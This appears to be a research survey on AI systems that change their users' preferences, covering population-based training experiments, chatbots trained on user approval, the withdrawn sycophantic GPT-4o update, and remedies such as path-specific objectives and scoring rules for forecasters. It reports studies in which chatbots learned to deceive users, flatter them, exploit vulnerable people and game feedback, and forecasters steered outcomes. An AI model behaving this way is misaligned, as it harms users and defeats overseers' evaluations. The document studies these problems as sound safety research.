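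A small initial trial protects people only if the harm stays within the trial and the developer notices it. If a chatbot seriously harms one user in 10,000, a trial with 1,000 users has a 90 percent chance of including no such case. Ending the trial may not undo its effects. A borrower who has defaulted keeps the bad credit record, and people who followed new accounts on X under its algorithmic feed would still see those accounts' posts after switching back to the chronological feed. The developer can't rerun the trial on the same people from the same starting point, and a model trained on their later behaviour will learn the changed state as its baseline.

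## Do learning systems exploit the chance to change their users?

A system can change its users even if nothing in its training favoured the change. A navigation app might clog a back road, for example, without being rewarded for the traffic jam. In other cases, training favours a behaviour because of its effect on people. A recommender trained for accuracy might come to show inflammatory articles because they drive some readers away and those who stay are easier to predict. An observer who saw only the result couldn't tell these cases apart. The difference matters because a system that scores better by changing people may change them more as it becomes more capable.

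### Incentives that are present, revealed and pursued

Krueger and colleagues say that an incentive for a behaviour is present if the behaviour would improve the system's score. A learning algorithm reveals the incentive if, with enough capacity and training, it would learn the behaviour more often than chance. Otherwise, the algorithm hides the incentive. A learner pursues the incentive if it behaves that way.

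In the news example, there is an incentive to drive readers away if some kinds of reader are easier to predict than others. An algorithm that fits each click separately hides this incentive because it ignores who comes back tomorrow. Even when an algorithm reveals the incentive, the learner may fail to pursue it, for instance because it can't learn which articles make people leave.

Good behaviour is weak evidence that a system is safe. A recommender that does not change its users may have an algorithm that hides the incentive to do so, or it may not be capable enough yet. Krueger and colleagues built two "unit tests" to distinguish these cases, using tasks so simple that a learner should pursue any incentive its algorithm reveals.

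### A prediction that makes the next one easier

In one test, a model repeatedly predicts two random numbers, A and B. Both average zero, so the model is meant to predict zero for each. But whenever it predicts more than 0.5 for B, A is exactly zero on the next step instead of varying.

Suppose both numbers normally have a variance of 1 and the loss is the sum of the squared errors. A model that always predicts zero has an average loss of 2. A model that always predicts 0.51 for B adds 0.26 to its loss on B but removes its loss on A, so its average loss is 1.26.

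Ordinary training passed this test. Gradient descent, the standard training method, adjusts each prediction in the direction that would have lowered the loss on the current data. The model's previous prediction has already determined how much A varies on the current step, so gradient descent treats a high prediction for B only as an error.

Krueger and colleagues then added an outer loop called population-based training, which developers use to tune settings such as the learning rate. It trains many learners in parallel and, at fixed intervals, compares their latest scores, replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth, and randomly varies every learner's settings. A learner that predicted 0.51 for B on the previous step now has to predict A, which is easy, so it scores well and the outer loop copies it. With large populations, the learners often failed the test, even though the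 loss function had not changed.

### A prisoner's dilemma against one's past self

In the other test, an agent chooses on each step whether to cooperate or defect. Its reward also depends on what it did on the previous step, which it can't observe:

| Previous action | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −½ | −1 |
| Cooperated | ½ | 0 |

Defecting always raises the present reward by ½ and lowers the next step's reward by 1. An agent that always cooperates averages 0 per step, and one that always defects averages −½. The designers set the discount factor to zero so that training counts only the present reward. The agent passes if it defects. Cooperating represents giving up reward now to improve the agent's own future conditions, as when a recommender shows a less popular article now to get a more predictable audience later.

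Without an outer loop, the agents almost always learned to defect. When population-based training served as the outer loop, they often learned to cooperate. A defector among cooperators earns ½ on its first step and −½ on every later one, while the cooperators keep earning 0, so the cooperators are usually ahead when the outer loop compares agents. Krueger and colleagues tried populations of 10, 100 and 1,000. Larger populations are more likely to include an unusually cooperative learner, and shorter intervals between comparisons give the outer loop more chances to copy it.

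The outer loop might reveal the incentive because it evaluates learners over a longer period. When Krueger and colleagues replaced population-based training with an outer loop that added up rewards over the whole interval, cooperation appeared only if the interval was longer than one step. But population-based training produced cooperation even when it compared scores after every step. Krueger and colleagues suggest that it also responds to a correlation, since an agent that cooperates now probably cooperated on the previous step and is now receiving the benefit.

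An experiment with no outer loop supports this explanation. The agent used Q-learning, which estimates the average reward for each action and usually picks the action with the higher estimate. If the agent cooperates for a while and then defects for a while, it mostly samples each action just after taking the same action, so cooperation looks about as good as defection. In 10 of 30 runs, the agent learned to cooperate most of the time, but only when the researchers started it in a favourable state with one invented memory of a bad result from defecting. Still, the result shows that setting the discount factor to zero does not guarantee that a learner will ignore its effect on the future.

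### Rotating the learners

Krueger and colleagues propose a remedy called context swapping, which runs one copy of the environment per learner and moves every learner to a different copy after each step. If there are more learners than steps between the outer loop's comparisons of scores, no learner returns to a copy within that interval. The benefit of cooperating therefore goes to whichever learner arrives next. If a cooperator and a defector swap places, the defector earns ½ and the cooperator earns −1, so the outer loop copies the defector.

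Context swapping reduced the unwanted behaviour to nearly the level of ordinary training in both tests. The main exception was a population of 10 learners with a comparison after every step, where agents still cooperated up to 20 percent of the time. With swapping, none of the Q-learning agents ended up mostly cooperating.

The method requires copies of the environment that don't influence each other and stay similar enough for one learner to do well in all of them. A simulated game can meet these conditions. A company could rotate its models among groups of users, but the groups would differ from the start and might talk to each other. Rotation would also keep a model from being rewarded for lasting benefits, such as when a tutoring app teaches a pupil something that makes the next lesson easier.

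### A simulated news recommender

Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news site with ten types of reader and ten types of article. A small neural network learned to predict which article each reader would click, and the site put one of the predicted articles at the top. Showing a topic to one type of reader always increased that type's interest in it. Readers also became more or less likely to return, depending on how much the top article interested them.

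The researchers built the simulation so that its readers change whatever the training method. Even without an outer loop, the audience usually consisted of a single type of reader after a few hundred steps, so a change in the audience doesn't by itself show that training favoured it. The experiment therefore tested whether an outer loop that selected for accuracy would produce more change than ordinary training.

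With 20 learners and a comparison every ten steps, population-based training raised accuracy faster than ordinary training. It also changed the mix of readers and their interests faster, and changed the interests more overall. Better predictions alone might explain some of this, so Krueger and colleagues compared the two methods at equal accuracy. Population-based training changed readers less than ordinary training did below 60 percent accuracy and more above it, which suggests that only fairly capable learners could exploit the incentive. The pattern held as long as the reader types started out about equally common and the mix of readers changed faster than their interests.

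Context swapping didn't help here. The copies of the site developed different audiences, so a model that suited one copy no longer suited the next. Swapping slowed learning under ordinary training and had no significant effect on how much population-based training changed the readers.

### Chatbots trained on simulated approval

The simulated news site uses simple rules for how readers change. A chatbot can influence its ratings in many more ways, including by deceiving the user. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained chatbots on approval from simulated users. They mainly used Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that had already been safety-trained. In each round, other language models played the users and gave a thumbs up or down, and the researchers trained the chatbot on those ratings before the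 next round.

| Setting | What the simulated user rewarded | What the chatbot learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy | Support for a harmful wish, such as returning to drugs | To encourage the wish |
| Booking a ticket | Not hearing that the booking tool had failed | To claim success, or talk the user out of the trip |
| Advice on a risky act | A good experience after trying it | To leave out the risks |
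| Politics | Agreement | To endorse even extreme views |

The harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. Larger models from another family, Gemma 2 (up to 27 billion parameters), also became more harmful. When Williams and colleagues had the trained therapy chatbot write out its reasoning before answering, it almost always justified harmful advice as good for the user.

Every user in these settings rewarded bad answers, which is unrealistic for therapy, so the researchers ran a version in which only 2 percent of users did. The chatbot learned to recognize these users from their background descriptions and encouraged their harmful wishes, while giving everyone else appropriate advice. The original descriptions hinted that these users were gullible or overdependent, but the result also held without that hint.

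Such targeting can raise a chatbot's ratings and still be hard to detect from the average, as an example with invented numbers illustrates. Suppose 2 percent of users are vulnerable, and encouraging a harmful habit raises their chance of giving a thumbs up from 30 to 90 percent but lowers everyone else's from 80 to 10 percent. A chatbot that gives everyone good advice gets a thumbs up 79 percent of the time, one that encourages everyone gets 12 percent, and one that encourages only the vulnerable users gets 80.2 percent. A developer who compared average ratings would see the targeted version as a slight improvement.

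Standard tests would not have caught it either. Scores on benchmarks for sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and toxicity often barely changed after training. When only 2 percent of users were vulnerable, the scores were no different from the original model's.

One of the two remedies Williams and colleagues tried was to mix ordinary safety data into the training data. This had little effect on the harmful behaviour, even when safety data made up as much as 75 percent of the total. It improved the benchmark scores, however, so a developer who relied on them would have thought the problem was solved.

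The other remedy used GPT-4o-mini to remove harmful conversations before training. This often reduced the harm, though no version worked best in every setting. In the therapy and politics settings, the filter caught most of the bad conversations, but the chatbot could still learn harmful behaviour from the borderline ones that remained. In the booking setting, filtering stopped the chatbot from falsely claiming success, but it learned instead to question whether the user should travel at all, which is harder to detect.

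The experiments show that a model can learn during training to find and exploit people who reward bad answers, if they exist, even when they are rare. The experiments can't show how often real people reward bad answers, because the researchers designed the simulated users to do so.

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) had two models of similar size compete for the approval of simulated customers, voters and social media readers. They did not design the audience to reward harm, but harm rose in nine of the ten combinations of model and harm measure. The share of one model's social media posts that contained disinformation rose from 1.7 to 4.8 percent. The exception was the other model's share, which fell from 7.8 to 5.5 percent.

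### Real users and newer models

Meta has trained chatbots on reactions from real users. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, fitted a reward model that predicted whether a user would respond to a message with a heart. They then trained a chatbot with 70 billion parameters on a mixture of predicted hearts, helpfulness and safety. In a live test, the version that gave hearts the most weight received 28 percent more hearts than a version that gave them no weight. Hearts were still rare, rising from about 1.0 to 1.3 per thousand messages.

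The same version scored 16 percent lower on the helpfulness reward model. The share of its messages containing "bye" rose from 0.72 to 2.8 percent, and it sometimes said goodbye in reply after reply. Users often leave a heart at the end of a chat, and in the training data, messages with "bye" were twice as likely to get one. The gains in hearts were largest in role-play, relationship support and companionship. Han and colleagues did not test whether the chatbot treated vulnerable users differently, or whether anyone's preferences changed.

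Another Meta team described a longer feedback loop in *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026), which covers 15 successive versions of a chatbot that plays characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. After the chatbot's public launch in July 2024, the team trained eight further versions partly on conversations with users, and seven of them increased engagement in seven-day tests. The team concluded that models predicting users' reactions were unsuitable as a direct reward, partly because people often give a thumbs up at the end of a conversation, when pleasantries are common, which biased the predictions towards flattery. It relied mainly on the preferences of trained annotators and used predicted reactions only to help choose training examples.

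That removes one direct reward for pleasing the user, but the team still judged each version by engagement, so people were doing the selecting in an outer loop. If a version makes its users more attached to the chatbot in the first days of a test, their extra use later that week counts in its favour. Selection among eight versions is far weaker than among hundreds of learners, and Nie and colleagues give no evidence that it favoured such an effect. But a seven-day test can't distinguish a more enjoyable chatbot from one that made its users more dependent.

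A hidden instruction to promote something can also lead newer models to exploit vulnerable people. Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Customer Never Sees the Goal*, tested 15 models as customer service assistants. They recorded which of two options each model recommended, then secretly instructed it to promote the other one. For example, an airline's assistant was told to steer a customer towards a $150 voucher instead of a $420 refund. Fourteen models followed such instructions, and 12 used the customer's distress or lack of money as a reason to accept.

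Among the nine open models, mentioning money trouble raised the rate of such exploitation by 10.4 percentage points more than saying that money was no problem. The three Gemini models promoted the hidden goal in 86 to 91 percent of replies under a plain instruction. GPT-6.1-sol did so in at most 2.1 percent of replies under any instruction. Recent models therefore differ greatly in how readily they exploit people when told to promote something. The experiment varied the models' instructions but not their training, so it doesn't show whether training on users' approval makes such behaviour more likely.

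Filtering out replies that exploit a vulnerability requires distinguishing them from ordinary sales talk. Jiang and colleagues asked general-purpose language models to do this. The models' average accuracy was at most 62 percent, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Detectors trained for the task reached 79 percent, but did worse on kinds of vulnerability that were missing from their training data.

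Developers could stop using feedback from users, but they would lose information. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, compared answers revised with and without access to users' comments. The comments led to significantly more successful corrections. When a correction was possible only because of a user's comment, language models acting as judges often preferred the uncorrected answer. Using such judges to filter feedback could discard useful complaints while letting subtle manipulation through.

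### The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew

In April 2025, OpenAI released and then withdrew an update to GPT-4o that made ChatGPT excessively agreeable. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI finished the release on Friday, April 25, saw the problem by Sunday and changed the model's system prompt that night. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

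The update combined several changes, including fresher data, changes to how ChatGPT used its memory of past conversations, and a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial to OpenAI on its own, but the company believed that together they "weakened the influence of our primary reward signal", which had kept sycophancy in check. It said that user feedback can favour agreeable answers and had probably amplified the shift. Memory sometimes made the effects worse, though OpenAI had no evidence that it did so broadly.

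Before release, OpenAI's automated evaluations of the update generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but none of the evaluations used to approve a release measured sycophancy. The company gave more weight to the users' approval and released the update, a decision it later called wrong. It has since promised to test for sycophancy before release and to let concerns about a model's behaviour block a launch even when user trials look good.

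The case shows that a chatbot used by hundreds of millions of people can become more sycophantic while the measures used to approve it look good. It is weaker evidence about the cause, because OpenAI changed several things at once, described its explanation as an early assessment, and didn't publish a comparison with an otherwise identical model trained without the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

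The case is even weaker as evidence that preferences changed, because people who already enjoyed agreement would have rated the update highly from the first day. Williams and colleagues call such exploitation "feedback gaming" and reserve "tampering" for deeper and more lasting influence, such as changing what users value. They classify their own results as gaming. An incentive to tamper may also have been present at OpenAI, since users who came to like flattery would have given more approval in later rounds of training. But a thumbs up rewards the answer just given, and nothing in the company's account indicates that training revealed that incentive to the model.

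The first account, OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, says the company had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give more weight to long-term satisfaction. This change could penalize flattery people later regret, but a longer horizon can also reward a system for changing what satisfies them. To find out whether a sycophantic chatbot changes preferences, researchers could randomly assign people to use either that chatbot or a more candid one for several months, then ask both groups to rate the same answers.

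## Can an objective be written so that changing people or outcomes brings no gain?

A recommender gains from making its readers more predictable because clicks from the readers it has changed count towards its score. To fix this with a better reward, a designer would have to rank the preferences a reader might end up with, and few readers would trust a company to do that. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) instead keeps the reward and changes which consequences of an action count towards it.

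### Leaving part of the world out of the score

Farquhar and colleagues call part of an agent's environment delicate if it is hard to write a reward for and if deliberate influence on it can easily do harm. Examples include a reader's political beliefs and a market price that traders may not legally manipulate. The designer rewards everything else, such as the bandwidth a video uses, as usual.

To find the dangerous incentives, the designer draws a diagram with an arrow from each thing to whatever it influences. If a chain of arrows runs from the agent's action through the reader's beliefs to the reward, the agent may have an instrumental control incentive over those beliefs, meaning that changing them is a way to earn more. A path-specific objective cuts the arrows that lead into the delicate part when it calculates the score. An action a normally earns U(a, Z_a), where Z_a is the delicate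 part as the action leaves it. Under the new objective it earns

U(a, Z_default),

where Z_default is how the delicate part would have developed under some default behaviour.

Suppose, as an invented example, that a news site shows a reader one article on each of ten visits. The reader clicks on 50 percent of calm articles and 40 percent of angry ones, but seeing one angry article raises the rate for angry articles to 80 percent. Ten calm articles would get an average of 5 clicks and ten angry ones would get 0.4 + 9 × 0.8 = 7.6, so ordinary long-term training favours angry articles. A path-specific objective scores every visit as if the reader's tastes had stayed the same. Ten angry articles then score 4 and ten calm ones score 5, so the objective favours calm articles.

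Farquhar and colleagues demonstrate the method with an agent trying to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long path gives a reward of 1. The short path would give 10, but a person is standing on it, and the agent can push them into the river without penalty. An ordinary agent pushes the person and takes the short path. If the designer marks the person's position as delicate and calculates rewards as if the person were still on the path, the agent gains nothing by pushing them, so it takes the long path.

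The agent still responds to changes it did not seek. When Farquhar and colleagues made it act at random 10 percent of the time, it sometimes barged by accident and then took the short path, which raised its average reward to 1.43. The objective also gives the agent no incentive to help the person out of the river.

They also tried the method on the simulated news site that Krueger and colleagues built. They treated readers' interests as delicate but not their loyalty, because they thought a site may earn loyalty through good service. To compare learners, the outer loop scored them with readers' interests set to a default. They tried three defaults: interests as they would develop under random recommendations, interests that follow a simple rule of thumb, and interests frozen at their starting values. In 100 runs, all three slowed the drift in interests without meaningful loss of accuracy.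 Context swapping also slowed the drift at first but led to more of it in the end.

The simulated readers' interests still drifted under every version, and even under a recommender that chose articles at random, because the readers grow fonder of whatever they see. Removing the incentive makes a system safe only if the delicate part is also "stable", which Farquhar and colleagues define as unlikely to be harmed by actions that don't aim to change it. They compare it to a puzzle box that opens under the right pressure in the right places but not through fumbling. A designer can show that something is unstable by finding one behaviour that damages it unintentionally, but nobody has a way to prove stability.

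This is the method's most serious weakness, and changing one number in the news example shows it. If the reader already clicks on 60 percent of angry articles, ten of them score 6 under the path-specific objective, more than the 5 for calm ones. The site then shows angry articles and changes the reader as much as before, although the change adds nothing to its score. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) counts such side effects as influence incentives. Under its definition, an objective has an influence incentive if every best policy makes people's preferences different from what they would be if the system did nothing.

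Calculating the score is also difficult outside a simulation. Farquhar and colleagues note that experiments can't in general identify path-specific effects that span more than one step. In the news example, the designer would need to know how readers would have responded to the same feed if it had not changed their tastes.

Later work applies the same analysis to other problems. *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (2023) removes the paths by which an agent gains from deceiving another player, and compares this with a shield, which monitors the agent and replaces unsafe actions with safe ones. *MONA* (2025) scores each action only by its immediate reward and an overseer's approval, which removes the incentive to control any later state, whether or not it is delicate. The agent still has an incentive to control the approval itself, so the method relies on an overseer whom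 a single action can't easily mislead.

### Penalizing changes in what people want

To limit side effects, a designer can penalize the change itself. In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) predict how a new recommender would shift people's preferences, then train it to avoid shifts that differ too much from ones they trust.

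The prediction comes from a neural network trained on records of what users saw and chose. The network estimates a user's next preferences from their history, and an assumed formula converts these into the probability that the user will choose each item on the next list. Training adjusts the estimates until the predicted choices match the real ones. To forecast the effect of an undeployed recommender, the developer has the recommender pick a list, uses the network to simulate the user's choice, adds both to the history and repeats.

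Carroll and colleagues then need a standard of comparison. They use two: the preferences a user started with, and "natural" preferences, which they define as those the user would develop under a recommender that picks at random. The recommender's objective at each step is

r(u_now) + ν₁ r(u_start) + ν₂ r(u_natural),

where r(u) is the value of the item the user picks to someone with preferences u, and ν₁ and ν₂ are weights. An item that people enjoy only because the recommender has changed them scores on the first term but not on the others.

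In the simulation, some preferences made users more predictable and therefore easier to engage, so a recommender could gain by shifting users towards those preferences. The table gives cumulative scores with equal weights. The "long-term" recommenders learned to maximize the total over many steps, while the "short-term" one considered only the next choice.

| Recommender | Value by current preferences | Value by starting preferences | Value by natural preferences | Total |
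|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short-term, no penalty | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.69 |
| Long-term, no penalty | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
| Long-term, penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |
| Long-term, penalty, trained on the learned user model | 5.48 | 5.61 | 4.43 | 15.52 |

Without a penalty, the long-term recommender engaged people most, but the choices it led them to make had slightly negative value when judged by their starting preferences. The penalized version had a higher total, as expected, since it was trained to raise that total. The penalty reduced engagement by 30 percent. Carroll and colleagues call this reduction slight, but a company that sells advertising might consider it large.

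The results also depend heavily on the model of users. Carroll and colleagues could check their estimates because they had programmed the users' preferences. A real platform observes only choices and has to assume a formula linking those choices to preferences. The estimates held up fairly well when they deliberately used a wrong formula. A wrong formula also predicted choices less accurately, which a real platform could detect.

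The learned model was least accurate about the recommenders it was most important to detect. When Carroll and colleagues trained an unpenalized recommender on it, the model estimated a total of 7.17, more than twice the true figure of 3.36. For the penalized one, the estimate of 15.15 was close to the true 15.52. The model still ranked the two correctly, but it would have misled a developer about how bad the unpenalized one was. One possible reason is that the training records contained few users whom a recommender had pushed so far. Leaving preference change out of the model altogether can be worse. According to *Harm Mitigation in Recommender Systems under User Preference Dynamics* (2024), a penalty for harmful content may then have no effect on the best policy.

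A penalty can also create a new reason to influence people. If a user loses interest in football after taking up the piano, the term for starting preferences still rewards the recommender for showing football clips, which may revive the old interest. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that a system pursuing this term alone would act to keep people as they were. A path-specific objective does not reward preventing change, but it sets no limit on how much people change.

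### Why a forecaster gains from steering

Like a recommender, a system that only makes forecasts can gain by changing outcomes. Developers usually train forecasters with a proper scoring rule, which is a formula, such as squared error, that gives an honest forecast the best average score. This guarantee assumes that the forecast doesn't affect the outcome. As the coin example showed, a forecaster with influence can accept a larger error to make the outcome less random.

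Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, give the example of a newspaper whose AI forecasts whether depositors will rush to empty a bank. If the paper prints the probability f, the actual chance of a run becomes

f − 1.5(f − 0.1)(f − 0.6)(f − 0.9).

Forecasts of 10, 60 and 90 percent therefore come true. The table compares them with two that don't:

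| Printed forecast of a run | Actual chance of a run | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 8.2% | 0.078 |
| 10% | 10% | 0.090 |
| 60% | 60% | 0.240 |
| 90% | 90% | 0.090 |
| 100% | 94.6% | 0.054 |

The best-scoring forecast is that a run is certain. Printing it ruins the bank almost every time, and it isn't even accurate.

Oesterheld and colleagues proved that no proper scoring rule avoids the problem in general. For every strictly proper rule (one under which only the honest forecast scores best when forecasts have no influence), they construct a case in which exactly one forecast would come true but a different one scores better. If the way the world responds to forecasts is drawn at random from a broad class of smooth responses, the best-scoring forecast almost never comes true exactly, unless it gives some outcome a probability of 0 or 1. In simulations with five possible outcomes,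 the distance between the best-scoring forecast and the resulting probabilities averaged 0.10.

For yes-or-no questions, a specially designed rule can make the error as small as the designer likes, if the forecast's influence has a known limit. But Oesterheld and colleagues proved that such a rule must make accuracy exponentially more important at some probabilities than at others. A human expert might stand to win millions of dollars for accuracy near two thirds and a few cents near one half. Chan (2022), in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, had also found a simple class of rules that discourages manipulation in a model of yes-or-no questions. With three or more outcomes, no proper rule can reduce the error below a minimum that depends on the forecaster's influence.

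A different remedy is to score only the error and ignore the randomness. Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025), in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*, show how to estimate the error from outcomes. If a forecast f covers n similar cases, and the event happens in a share s of them, the estimate is

(s − f)² − s(1 − s)/(n − 1).

The second term removes the part of the gap that is due to chance. A forecaster who minimizes this estimate has no reason to announce that a bank run is certain, because a forecast of 100 percent is off by 5.4 points while three other forecasts are exactly right. But the method needs at least two comparable cases, so it can't score a forecast about one particular bank. It also rates the forecasts of 10 and 90 percent as equally good, although depositors would not see them that way.

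Ordinary retraining has the same drawback. Oesterheld and colleagues note that when there are several stable forecasts, the one a developer reaches depends on accidents such as the starting point.

### Setting forecasters against each other

People often use a forecast to make a decision that affects the outcome being forecast. *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2025) describes an intensive care unit that gives extra care to patients whose forecast risk of death is above 70 percent. One type of patient has a 90 percent risk without extra care and a 20 percent risk with it. The forecast with the lowest squared error is exactly 70 percent, because the patient then gets no extra care and the forecast is only 20 percentage points below the actual risk of 90 percent.

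As in Kim and Perdomo's method, the hospital could ask instead for a forecast for each decision, and choose the decision with the lower risk. The forecast no longer changes what happens once the hospital has decided, but it still influences the decision. An honest forecaster says the risk of death is 90 percent without extra care and 20 percent with it, so the patient gets extra care, and the average squared error is 0.16. A forecaster who instead says that 95 percent would die even with extra care persuades the hospital to withhold it. The error is then only 0.09, because an outcome with a 90 percent chance is easier to predict than one with a 20 percent chance. Nobody tests the false forecast, since no patient of this type gets the extra care.

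Othman and Sandholm proved in 2010 that no scoring rule that treats all outcomes alike can make a single forecaster support the best decision every time. One alternative is to reward the forecaster according to how good the outcome is. Boeken and colleagues show that adding a small reward for accuracy can also make the forecast for the chosen action honest. But the hospital would then have to put a value on every outcome, which a purely predictive system was supposed to avoid.

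Hudson's solution uses at least two forecasters and gives each its accuracy score minus the average score of its rivals. For each decision, the hospital believes the most favourable forecast. Suppose both forecasters falsely say that 95 percent would die with extra care, so the hospital withholds it and both score zero. If one switches to the true figure of 20 percent, the hospital provides the care and the rival's forecast proves badly wrong. The honest forecaster gains 0.56, so each has an incentive to abandon the shared lie. If only one lies, the patient still gets the care and the liar loses 0.56. Making patients' outcomes easier to predict would improve both accuracy scores equally and leave the difference unchanged.

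Hudson proved that under this scheme it is a Nash equilibrium for everyone to be honest, and that the decision maker picks the best action in every equilibrium. Among rules that treat outcomes alike, only zero-sum rules of this form have that property, so developers can't expect ordinary training for accuracy to produce it.

In a toy experiment by Hudson, neural networks forecast eight outcomes for each of eight actions, and a simulated decision maker used the forecasts to choose one action. Hudson deliberately let training exploit the effect of forecasts on the choice. Ordinary training made the networks more accurate about the chosen action but less accurate across all actions, and the decision maker's results stopped improving early. Zero-sum training improved accuracy on both measures, and the decision maker did better. It also reduced manipulation in networks that had already learned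 it. A version of zero-sum training that compared two slightly different forecasts from one network reduced manipulation faster than simply removing the reward for influence.

The proofs assume that all the forecasters know the same things. Suppose the hospital averages two forecasts, and one comes from a rival who knows nothing about intensive care and always says 50 percent. The rival's squared error is always 0.25, and the informed forecaster leads by 0.09 if the patient gets extra care and by 0.16 if not. If the informed forecaster claims a 95 percent risk with extra care, the average forecast is 72.5 percent with extra care and 70 percent without. The hospital therefore withholds the care, and the forecaster again gains by lying. Two copies of one model would share most of their knowledge, but Hudson leaves open what happens when forecasters have different information.

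### Keeping consequences out of training

All these scoring rules address forecasters that pursue the best possible score, including by influencing outcomes, but ordinary training may not produce such forecasters. If a model gives one self-fulfilling forecast 70 percent of the time and another 30 percent, the resulting training data has the same proportions, so the split stays about the same even if the second is easier to predict. An online essay, *Predictors as Agents*, originally argued that a powerful enough predictor would choose whichever self-fulfilling forecast was easiest to get right, but an update retracts the argument. The risk is greater if developers select models by their long-term accuracy in use. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) warns that a good strategy for achieving such accuracy might be to make the world more predictable.

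*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) therefore proposes a rule for the whole training process. The predictor learns from a fixed set of data, and developers may not reward, rank or select versions of it according to what happened after release. The predictor can still forecast the effects of publishing a forecast. If several forecasts would each come true if published, separate software chooses among them by explicit criteria that people can audit. In the bank example, that software could be told to publish 10 percent instead of 90.

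This makes explicit a choice that is implicit in an ordinary scoring rule, but somebody still has to write the criteria. The proposal is also far from a finished system. Bengio and colleagues state what data preparation must achieve but give no algorithm for it, and their proof assumes that training does not happen to favour dangerous predictors. Their rule also lets developers add observed consequences to the data for a later training run, and those data could lack treated patients, as the radiotherapy hospital's new records did.

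### Changes that people want

Path-specific objectives and preference penalties both compare people with what they would have been like otherwise, so designers have to decide what "otherwise" means. Carroll and colleagues would ideally use a person who could see and take in everything available, but they chose random recommendations as a practical substitute. This is a strange standard for someone who joined a video site to learn to cook, because their growing taste for cooking would count as a departure from the baseline.

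Ashton and Franklin (2022), in *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences*, object to both methods for this reason. A meta-preference is a preference about one's own preferences. Somebody may enjoy a film and wish they didn't, and one of the two researchers dislikes mushrooms but would like to like them. People also care how their tastes change, and may welcome a change that comes from learning but resent the same change if somebody engineered it. Two users could therefore see the same videos and change in the same way, but only one would have cause to complain, and no analysis of what caused the change could identify which one.

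Ashton and Franklin suggest that a recommender could tell users how an item is likely to change them and ask for consent, much as film ratings warn viewers. It could also show users what it has inferred about their tastes and let them correct any mistakes. *Recommended Selves* (2026) likewise concludes that a recommender would have to ask users which tastes they want to have, because their behaviour doesn't reveal this. A click on celebrity gossip looks the same whether or not the person wishes they cared less about it.

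Asking people what they want also influences them, though. *Social Media Feed Elicitation* (2026) studied people describing the feed they wanted and found that they often formed their preferences during the conversation, by adopting, editing or rejecting options the system proposed. A system rewarded for engagement could propose options that increase engagement. Ashton and Franklin concede that a recommender might first change people's meta-preferences and then change their tastes with apparent permission. They consider meta-preferences more stable than ordinary preferences, but nobody knows how hard meta-preferences are to change.

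A designer could treat the meta-preferences as delicate. The recommender could then help a user come to like mushrooms, but it would get no credit for persuading anyone to want a new taste. This would remove the incentive for the two-step manipulation, though it could still happen as a side effect. The designer would also need a rule for users who sincerely change their minds about what they want to become, since following their earlier wishes would require different recommendations from following their later ones.

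## If the system changes what people want, whose judgement should count?

Suppose Alice, worried about her health, asks her AI assistant to refuse if she later asks for unhealthy food. Some weeks later she tells it to forget that and order a burger. The assistant must override either her earlier judgement or her present one. The choice is harder if the assistant helped to change her mind. An assistant trained to maximize her future satisfaction might learn that soothing her worries works better than encouraging her to eat well, which would leave her eating badly but sincerely content.

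The example comes from *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, in which Carroll, Foote and colleagues ask which of a person's preferences a system should serve when its actions can change them. They compare eight answers, each of which either allows influence people may object to or can stop the system from doing anything useful.

### A decision model with changing preferences

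An ordinary MDP has one reward function. A Dynamic Reward MDP (DR-MDP) has a family of reward functions and keeps track of which one the person currently holds. It specifies:

- S, the possible states of the outside world
- Θ, the person's possible states of mind
- A, the system's possible actions
- T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a), the probability of each next state of the world and of the person's mind
- R_θ(s, a, s′), the reward for a step as judged by someone in the state of mind θ.

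Here θ describes a person, including anything that affects how they evaluate a step, such as beliefs and moods. In performative prediction, θ stood for a model's parameters. In practice, R_θ would be the reward function that a good reward-learning method inferred from the person at that moment.

The reward function given by any θ can be used to evaluate any step, even one that happens when the person is in a different state of mind. For example, someone sober can object in advance to an offer they would gladly accept when drunk. A DR-MDP is normatively ambiguous if no single policy is best according to every reward function the person could have.

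The model also defines influence relative to a baseline, called the natural reward evolution. This is the probability distribution over sequences of reward functions, θ₀, θ₁ and so on, that would result if the system always did nothing. A policy influences the person if it produces a different distribution, and an objective has an influence incentive if all its optimal policies influence the person.

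### Bob and the conspiracy theories

In the main example, a system can expose a man called Bob to conspiracy theories at each step, or do nothing. Exposure makes him a conspiracy theorist by the next step, and doing nothing returns him to his original outlook. The two versions of Bob judge these actions as follows:

| Who judges | Doing nothing | Exposing Bob to conspiracies |
|---|---|---|
| Original Bob | 10 | −100 |
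| Bob as a conspiracy theorist | −100 | 100 |

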